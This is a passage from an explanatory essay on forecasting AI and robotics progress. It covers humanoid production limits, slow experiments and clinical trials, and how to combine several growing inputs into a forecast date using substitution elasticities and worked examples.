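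These models are still slow. On the hardest tasks of another test with real robots, the best language model fully completed one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) projects that if the pace since September continues for a year, the success rate will reach about nine in ten, at 3 minutes and $12 per task. Computation would still cost about $240 an hour, because the projected savings come only from failing less often. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $1.50 for the same three minutes. Cheaper computation, which the projection doesn't include, would narrow the gap.

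Playground, which sells robot evaluations, based the faster trend on less than three months of data. If progress returns to its pace of the previous two years, the success rate will be only about a quarter. But slow progress was also a poor basis for forecasts. Robots made no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, and then the leading model's odds of beating a rival on them rose 21-fold in three months. Before the autumn, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, and did better when supervising an already trained controller.

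Some weaknesses may come from the way language models work. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, describes long pauses between commands while a model thinks or waits for the internet connection. A robot can still sort brackets with these pauses, but it would be too slow to catch a falling glass. The author suspects that developers can overcome this problem.

### Data about physical action

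Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, but nobody had a comparable record of how hard to grip an egg or which way to turn a stuck lid. Robot developers therefore make their own data. Usually a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the developers train a model on the recordings, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

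Recording 300 two-minute demonstrations for each of a thousand tasks takes 10,000 hours, or only about five years of work for one person. But a robot trained on 300 demonstrations in one kitchen may fail in another where the cups hang from hooks, and covering every kind of room and object multiplies the hours.

The same interviewee designed a set of challenges for robots and expected some of them, such as putting a key in a lock, to require a sense of touch. Robots did those tasks with cameras alone once developers added more video demonstrations.

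General-purpose models may need fewer demonstrations. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee connecting GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asking it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The model produced a very good painting after five rounds. But knowledge from text has gaps. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in a simulated test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles. Four leading general models in that test beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best specialised model at general manipulation.

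By late November, language models held the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every specialised model. They had improved much faster at robot tasks than at coding. Playground suspects that developers now train them specifically for robots. If so, physical data still matters.

Simulators can supply some of that data, and Google already uses its Gemini 4 Argon model to generate simulated training scenes from real ones. Working robots can supply more, because every attempt shows what happened when the robot moved. But this supply grows only as fast as companies build and sell robots.

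### How many robots can factories build?

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research or marketing. Output has been doubling every six months, but the base is so small that the trend is weak evidence about mass production. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money were no obstacle.

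They first look at earlier surges in demand. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after each surge.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
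| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out both rubber and drones. They assume that the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Output at the end of 2030 is then between

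200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million a year

and

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million a year

which they round to 10 to 30 million.

They then look for the parts that would run out first. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn the fast, weak spin of a motor into slow, strong movement at a joint. Factories make about 3 million reducers of the type used in hips and thighs each year, and a humanoid needs six. Even if all of them went into humanoids, that would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. A second type, common in elbows, gives the same limit. Robots with skilful hands could need three times as many reducers or more, though jobs such as moving boxes in a warehouse don't require such hands.

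Reducers are easier to make than computer chips because they don't need clean rooms and have much looser tolerances. Denain and Rivière think production could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if there is enough demand. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China when funding is not a constraint and more than two years in most Western countries, although a Western carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. Most of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity.

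Taking parts and factories into account, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. If annual output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 to 10 million over three years, manufacturers would build fewer than 8 million robots in that time. That is less than one for every hundred manual workers, even if the world has only a billion of them. Good control software in 2027 would therefore not automate most physical work by 2030. But it could transform a few industries, and other machines, such as wheeled robots and drones, are much easier to produce in large numbers.

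Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, is far more optimistic. He starts from a price of $100,000 per humanoid and output of perhaps 10,000 a year, and assumes each doubling of production cuts costs by 20 percent. The price would fall to $10,000 after a little over ten doublings, when factories would be making about 13 million a year. Todd thinks output could reach a billion a year within five years if manufacturers converted car factories and other industrial plants to build them.

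Todd bases his figure on the amount of material that car factories handle. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, which together weigh more than a billion humanoids would. But a billion humanoids would also need 6 billion of the reducers used in hips and thighs, about 2,000 times current production. Reaching that number in five years would require output to grow 4.6-fold every year, about as fast as American production of synthetic rubber grew during the Second World War. The rubber industry sustained that pace for about four years, so Todd's figure isn't impossible, but it depends on a part he didn't track, whose production would need the fastest growth in the table.

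### Experiments that take a minimum amount of time

Laboratory research needs physical work as well, and some of its steps take a long time however good the scientist or robot is. Cells have to divide, animals have to age and patients have to get better or worse. A research programme that works in rounds takes

Total time = number of rounds × (time to design + time to test)

If each round of research takes three weeks of design and three weeks of testing, AI that designs instantly can at most halve the length of a round. To save more time, researchers must shorten the test or run fewer rounds.

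| Step | Typical duration | How researchers can avoid the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a million human cells from one | 3 weeks | Use bacteria, or a mixture that makes proteins without living cells |
| Testing whether a drug causes cancer in rats | 2 years | Run it alongside trials in people, or rely on other evidence |
| Seeing whether a drug prevents heart attacks | Several years | Recruit more patients, or measure cholesterol instead |
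| Building a large telescope | 10 years | Reanalyse old observations |

The first figure follows from the speed of cell division. Growing a million cells from one takes about 20 doublings, and many human cell lines double about once a day. The bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, so it can reach a million cells in less than seven hours. The telescope figure fits the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. Work on the site began in 2015, and the observatory released its first images in 2025.

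Whether more resources can shorten a clinical trial depends on what its doctors are waiting for. If they need to see a certain number of heart attacks, then

Trial length ≈ events needed / (patients × yearly rate of events)

If a trial needs 150 events and 2 percent of patients have one each year, it takes seven and a half years with 1,000 patients and nine months with 10,000. This is why Pfizer and BioNTech could test their Covid-19 vaccine so quickly in 2020. They recruited more than 43,000 volunteers and had American authorisation within five months of starting the final phase. But if a drug takes two years to affect the disease, nine months is too short, however many patients take part. Late side effects cause the same problem, and regulators wanted at least two months of follow-up for half the vaccine volunteers.

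Researchers can skip a test if something else predicts its result well enough. Since 2022, international guidelines have allowed drug companies to skip the two-year rat study when other evidence makes the result clear. In 2025, the US drug regulator announced a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibody drugs with computer models and lab-grown human tissue. AI could make many more such predictions, but someone has to check them against real outcomes before relying on them, and for diseases that develop slowly those outcomes take years to collect.

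### Faster design, slow trials

AI can greatly speed up protein design, but the proteins still have to be made and tested in a laboratory. In 2025 Chai Discovery used its Chai-2 model to design antibodies, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 52 targets. It made at most 20 designs for each target, and for half of the targets at least one design worked. Going from design to laboratory results took about two weeks, while older methods, such as immunising animals or screening enormous collections of antibodies, can take months. Making and testing the proteins became the slow part of the search. An antibody that attaches to its target is only a starting point for a medicine, and the company has yet to show that these antibodies are safe and useful in patients.

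The drug company Insilico Medicine reports that its projects between 2021 and 2024 took about 13 months on average to go from the start to a molecule ready for safety studies. It puts the usual time at two and a half to four years. Insilico is comparing its own projects with an industry average, so differences between projects may explain some of the gap.

Rentosertib is a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped to choose both its target and the molecule, which took about 18 months. A trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, found that lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on average at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with a placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so larger trials have to confirm the result. Each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks, but the trial took more than a year, largely because patients joined one by one. Recruiting at more hospitals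 could have shortened the trial, so biology alone didn't determine its length.

Suppose a drug normally takes 12 years to develop, and AI cuts the search for a molecule from three years to one. Development then takes 10 years, and even an instant search would only cut it to nine. AI could help more by choosing better drugs, because about nine in ten of those that enter human trials fail. If AI doubled the share that succeed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. Approvals per dollar have risen since about 2010, which suggests that choosing better targets can make such a difference.

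Automated laboratories let AI run many experiments at once. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's machines prepared and tested them, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40 percent. Thousands of mixtures can react at the same time, but each batch had to finish before GPT-5 could use the results to design the next.

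### Robots that build robots

*The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could make the physical economy grow far faster despite such delays. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers and build more robots and factories. The essay estimates that this system could double in size about once a year with current physical technology. The third stage relies on nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things on a very small scale. Nobody has yet developed such machines for general manufacturing.

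The first stage doesn't depend on robots. A worker with a headset could follow an AI system's instructions and do skilled repairs after very little training, and so could people who had lost desk jobs. These workers would substitute for robots while factories expanded. But workers also need machines, vehicles and materials. If Davidson's guess of a sixfold rise without new equipment is right, a tenfold rise would require a lot of construction.

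Robots that build robots would help most if labour were scarce. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Any large industrial country could find that many workers. In the first few years, the scarce inputs are reducers and finished factories. Robots could help there too, by making parts and working on building sites at night, but only after manufacturers had delivered many robots. Denain and Rivière's figures exclude this effect and any help from superintelligent managers, but they expect robots to speed up production after the first few waves.

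For robot production to double every year, the whole supply chain also has to double every year. If factories double their output of robots but mines, steelworks and makers of reducers expand by only 30 percent a year, growth in robot production will soon slow to 30 percent as well. A factory that takes nine months to build also has only three months left in the year to produce enough to replace itself.

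Some of these delays probably aren't caused by physical limits. The same kind of factory takes more than twice as long to build in the West as in China, where suppliers are close together and can work out problems quickly. AI could copy the faster methods and perhaps improve on them. But concrete needs time to harden, and no country has yet built a complex factory in a few weeks.

The doubling time matters more than the exact starting point. If manufacturers are making 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and output then doubles every year, they will have built a billion by early 2037. If output doubles every six months, they will reach a billion in mid-2034, and if it doubles every two years, in 2041.

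## How can a forecaster allow for several inputs?

Electricity, data, experiments and robots all expand at different rates, and a forecaster who wants to include them needs a way to get from those rates to a date. One procedure has four steps:

1. List the inputs that the result cannot do without.
2. Estimate each input's growth rate, its lead time, and how much of it is idle today.
3. State how well the inputs replace one another, as a value or range for the elasticity of substitution, σ.
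4. Calculate a date for each plausible combination of these estimates, and publish the whole spread.

Forecasters can easily list too many inputs. Two useful tests from Gwern's checklist for forecasters are how many ways there are to perform each function and whether any step is a bottleneck that nobody can avoid, redefine or overcome with brute force. Precision reducers belong on the list for humanoid robots, but a forecast of automated parcel delivery can leave them out because drones can deliver parcels without them.

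For the second step, *Better Forecasts, Better Plans, Better Results* (Vanston, 2003) shows how to use a lead time, with a forecast of high-definition television that Vanston's consulting firm made in 1993. The firm expected the industry to agree on technical standards in 1995 and reasoned that few people would buy the new sets before then. Similar products had taken about five years after agreement on standards to reach 1 percent of households, so the firm forecast 1 percent in 2000. By early 2003, between 1 and 2 percent of American households owned a set, so the forecast was at most about three years early. This is weak evidence for the method, because it is a single success that Vanston chose himself.

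### Five years or fifteen

Suppose a result needs a 1,000-fold rise in combined input. Compute grows fourfold a year, and a second input of equal weight, perhaps skilled staff, grows 1.5-fold. A single-driver forecast uses compute alone:

Years = ln(1,000) / ln(4) = 5.0

With both inputs, the forecaster looks for the number of years, t, at which the CES function reaches 1,000:

(½ × 4^(ρt) + ½ × 1.5^(ρt))^(1/ρ) = 1,000, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

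At σ = 1, the combined input grows 2.45-fold a year (the square root of 4 × 1.5), and the answer is 7.7 years. For other values of σ, a spreadsheet can find t by trial and error. The table also shows what happens if the second input later speeds up to match compute.

| σ | Second input grows 1.5-fold throughout | Fourfold after six years | Fourfold after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 years | 5.9 years | 5.7 years |
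| 1 | 7.7 years | 7.1 years | 6.0 years |
| 0.5 | 15.3 years | 8.7 years | 6.6 years |

At σ = 0.5, the combined input can never exceed twice the second input, so the forecast depends mainly on when the second input will have grown 500-fold. The AI Futures Model's σ of 0.87 gives 9.3 years, nearly double the compute-only forecast, even though the inputs are only mild complements at that value.

A forecaster can also use the calculation to see which number deserves more research. At σ = 0.5, cutting the growth of compute from fourfold to threefold doesn't change the date to the nearest tenth of a year, while raising the growth of the second input from 1.5-fold to twofold brings it forward from 15.3 years to 9.0. At σ = 2, the slower growth of compute delays the date by a year and a half, and the faster growth of the second input brings it forward by about a month. Idle capacity also affects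 the date. At σ = 0.5, starting with ten times as much of the second input as a balanced mix requires shortens the 15.3 years to 11.1.

Relieving the bottleneck makes the largest difference in the table. Suppose people respond to the shortage immediately, but new training programmes or factories take three years to deliver. If the second input then grows as fast as compute, the forecast at σ = 0.5 falls from 15.3 years to 6.6. A forecaster who identified the bottleneck but extended the second input's old growth rate for 15 years would be more than eight years too late, while one who ignored the bottleneck would be less than two years too early. Each further year of lead time adds about eight months. Matching compute is a generous assumption, and if the second input speeds up only to twofold growth, the forecast is 10.2 years.

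### From one date to a range

If the forecaster treats the three values of σ as equally likely, and likewise the three histories of the second input, each of the nine dates in the table has a probability of one in nine. The median is 6.6 years and the average is 7.7. Eight of the nine dates fall between 5.7 and 8.7 years, and the ninth is 15.3. The compute-only date of 5.0 years is earlier than all of them.

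Equal probabilities are only a starting point, and using them here means treating σ and the response to a shortage as unrelated. A shortage hurts most when σ is low, so that is when people have the most reason to relieve it. The 15-year outcome therefore probably has less than a one-in-nine chance.

Growth rates need ranges as well. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat a technology's progress as a steady trend plus random shocks that accumulate, and tested the resulting error estimates on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, where one year's shock is unrelated to the next, the typical error in the logarithm of the forecast is

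s × √(τ + τ²/m)

Here s is the typical size of a year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data behind the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in measuring the trend.

If s is 0.2 and m is 10 for both inputs in the example, the forecast of compute five years ahead is typically off by a factor of 1.7. Compute grows fourfold a year, so it takes about five months to make up that difference. The forecast of the second input fifteen years ahead is typically off by a factor of 3.4, which takes three years to make up. A forecast date that depends on a slow input should therefore have a much wider range.

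The same applies to the requirement itself. If the result needs 10,000 times the input instead of 1,000, the compute-only date is 1.7 years later, and the date at σ = 0.5 with no relief is 5.7 years later.

### Prices, spending and queues

A forecaster can also watch for signs that an input is becoming the limit. The most obvious is its price. In the example, after three years compute has grown 64-fold and the second input only 3.4-fold. If companies pay for each input according to what a little more of it would add, prices and spending change as follows, starting from an equal split of the budget:

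| σ | Price of the second input relative to compute | Its share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up 4.4-fold | 19% |
| 1 | Up 19-fold | 50% |
| 0.5 | Up 360-fold | 95% |

The relative price rises in all three cases, including the one where the second input delays the result by less than a year. The share of spending distinguishes the cases better, because it falls if the inputs are substitutes and rises if they are complements.

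Prices can also rise for temporary reasons. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) note that solar power had recently become more expensive, partly because of material costs, and that industry experts expected the increase to be temporary. The experts were right, and solar power then became much cheaper. In other cases, a scarce input stays cheap because sellers ration it, as Anthropic did when it cut customers' quotas at busy times.

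Cunningham and colleagues point out that in a company that minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. If experiments take 60 percent of a research budget, 1 percent more experiments should produce 0.6 percent more research effort. If a company doesn't minimise its costs, its spending shares still show what it believes about each input.

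Those beliefs can be wrong. From 2020 to 2022, developers put their extra compute into larger models, when training on more text would have helped more. Public text also cost them very little, so its share of spending would have stayed small however scarce it became. A share can also rise simply because an input has just become useful, as with OpenAI's coding agents.

A queue is a sign that demand exceeds supply at the current price, but its length is a poor measure of the gap. Customers who expect a shortage may order from several suppliers and later cancel. Many of the power projects waiting for an American grid connection may never go ahead. The waiting times of recently completed projects and the number of projects that dropped out are better evidence.

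### Measurements that only AI companies can supply

Outsiders can count data centres from satellite images, but most of the inputs to AI research are invisible to them. Cunningham and colleagues list the measurements that AI companies could feasibly publish. These bear most directly on the procedure:

| Request | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Uncertain estimates |
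| Research staff, by seniority and role | Total staff, growing two- to threefold a year |
| Spending on experiment compute, by area and over time | Estimates for a few companies |
| Spending on compute to run AI researchers, by area and over time | Almost nothing |
| Total research spending each year, with an index of input prices | Some spending estimates, but no series over time |
| Spending on data | Very few estimates |
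| AI systems' performance on real training problems | Benchmark scores |
| Randomised trials of how much a more capable model helps researchers | Mostly surveys of staff |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of compute | Estimates that mostly assume scale makes no difference |

The spending figures matter because they give each growth rate its weight. Suppose that experiments take 60 percent of a company's research budget and grow threefold a year, staff take 30 percent and grow twofold, and AI researchers take 10 percent and grow tenfold. Research effort then grows by

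3^0.6 × 2^0.3 × 10^0.1 = 3.0-fold a year

If the share for staff is 10 percent and the share for AI researchers is 30 percent, the same growth rates imply that research effort grows 4.1-fold. A forecaster who knows all three growth rates exactly still needs the shares to work out how fast research effort is growing.

The list doesn't cover lead times, so forecasters would have to get those from the companies that supply chips and electrical equipment. The list also depends on how much companies are willing to publish, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's most informative evidence.

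### Every extra input is another guess

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, one of which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter alone can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its assumptions are deliberately cautious, and it came out before the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, so its 2032 date for 99% automation of AI R&D may well be too late.

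The simpler model still has both labour and compute as inputs, with σ = 1. Changing the weight between them hardly affected its date, because both were growing quickly. In the worked example, σ also makes little difference when the second input grows quickly. If that input grows threefold a year instead of 1.5-fold, the answers at σ = 2, 1 and 0.5 are 5.4, 5.6 and 5.8 years. METR's date depended much more on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to automate each further part of research.

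A long list of requirements can also make success look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He named six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. The same reasoning would have given him a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75 percent. The article *multiple stage fallacy* argues that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable, but a candidate who has passed four stages is more likely to pass the fifth.

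A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of several steps if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. But people find that hard to do. They also avoid numbers close to 100 percent, which matters over many steps, because ten steps at 98 percent each give an 82 percent chance of success, while ten at 80 percent give 11 percent. With AI inputs, failing to account for the earlier steps is a serious problem, because the investment that pays for chips also pays for power stations. It is therefore more useful to estimate how likely the power is to arrive on time if the chips do.

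Counting routes to success can cause the reverse error, as the title *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65 percent. If each has only a 5 percent chance, that falls to 40 percent.

The CES calculation is less sensitive to these errors than a checklist, because a missing input lowers output instead of ruling out the result. An estimate based on the tightest of several constraints is more sensitive, because adding a constraint can lower it but never raise it.

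### Do simple models forecast better?

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) is the broadest comparison of the two approaches. It covers 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and simple methods did as well as complex ones or better in 84 percent of them. In the 25 papers with usable numbers, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average. Green and Armstrong classified the methods themselves and call their assessment crude.

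They also count a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. In one of their best examples, nine established statistical models of American presidential elections used 27 different variables between them. A model that included all 27 with equal weights had an error 48 percent lower than the typical original model's and 29 percent lower than the best one's. Adding variables helped there because nobody had to estimate a separate weight for each.

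Green and Armstrong also recommend splitting a problem into parts when the forecaster has good information about each part and different forces drive the parts. In one study, forecasting traffic accidents separately for urban and other roads was more accurate in at least 76 percent of comparisons. Green and Armstrong warn that splitting may not help when the forecaster has little data on each part, and that multiplying the parts together can multiply the errors.

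Nagy and colleagues took cost and production data for 62 technologies and tested how well several formulas, given only the data up to an earlier date, predicted later costs. Two of the formulas use a single input. In Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and in Wright's law they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the main comparison. Another, which used both annual and cumulative production, did worse than Wright's law in long-range forecasts.

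The two laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially, so time and production rose together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. If the drivers behind two forecasts have moved together, agreement between the forecasts is therefore weak confirmation of either one. Like the retrospective studies of forecasts, these tests mostly extend trends in the outcome itself, so they don't show that a forecaster can safely infer one quantity from another.

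Complex models can beat simple ones when there is enough data. In the *M5 accuracy competition* (2021), 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of sales at Walmart, using more than five years of daily records for 30,490 combinations of product and store. The best simple benchmark was a form of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent days more weight. The winning team's error was 22.4 percent lower than the benchmark's, but only 7.5 percent of teams beat the benchmark. Another 257 teams submitted a forecast that would have beaten it but chose a worse one as their final entry.

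AI forecasters have no data comparable to Walmart's records. METR thinks testing even its eight-parameter model on the years before 2025 is probably impossible, because AI did so little AI research then. But averaging forecasts is easy to copy from the competition. The winning team averaged six models for each forecast, and Green and Armstrong's review found that simple averages of several forecasts are hard to beat. A forecaster who can't decide whether to include a second input can average the forecasts with and without it. In the worked example with σ = 1, the average is 6.3 years.

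### When one input is enough

Vanston recommends extrapolation when the forces behind a trend are well defined and fairly constant, and considers it of limited value when they are changing. For AI, this favours forecasting from one input while the inputs grow together or while the tracked input is the bottleneck.

A forecaster can check whether a second input is worth including by calculating the date with and without it, at a high and a low σ. At threefold growth, the second input in the example adds less than ten months to the compute-only date, while a tenfold error in the requirement moves that date by 1.7 years. Including the input would therefore improve the forecast very little, and it would require two more guesses, the input's growth rate and σ. At 1.5-fold growth, the input can add ten years, so including it with even rough guesses is better than leaving it out.

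Some inputs could matter a great deal, but nobody can estimate their growth. One example is the training data that AI systems need for work that is hard to check. For these inputs, a forecaster can keep the simple model and adjust the forecast date by judgment, as Lifland did for data. If the forecaster states the size of the adjustment separately, readers can replace it when better measurements appear.
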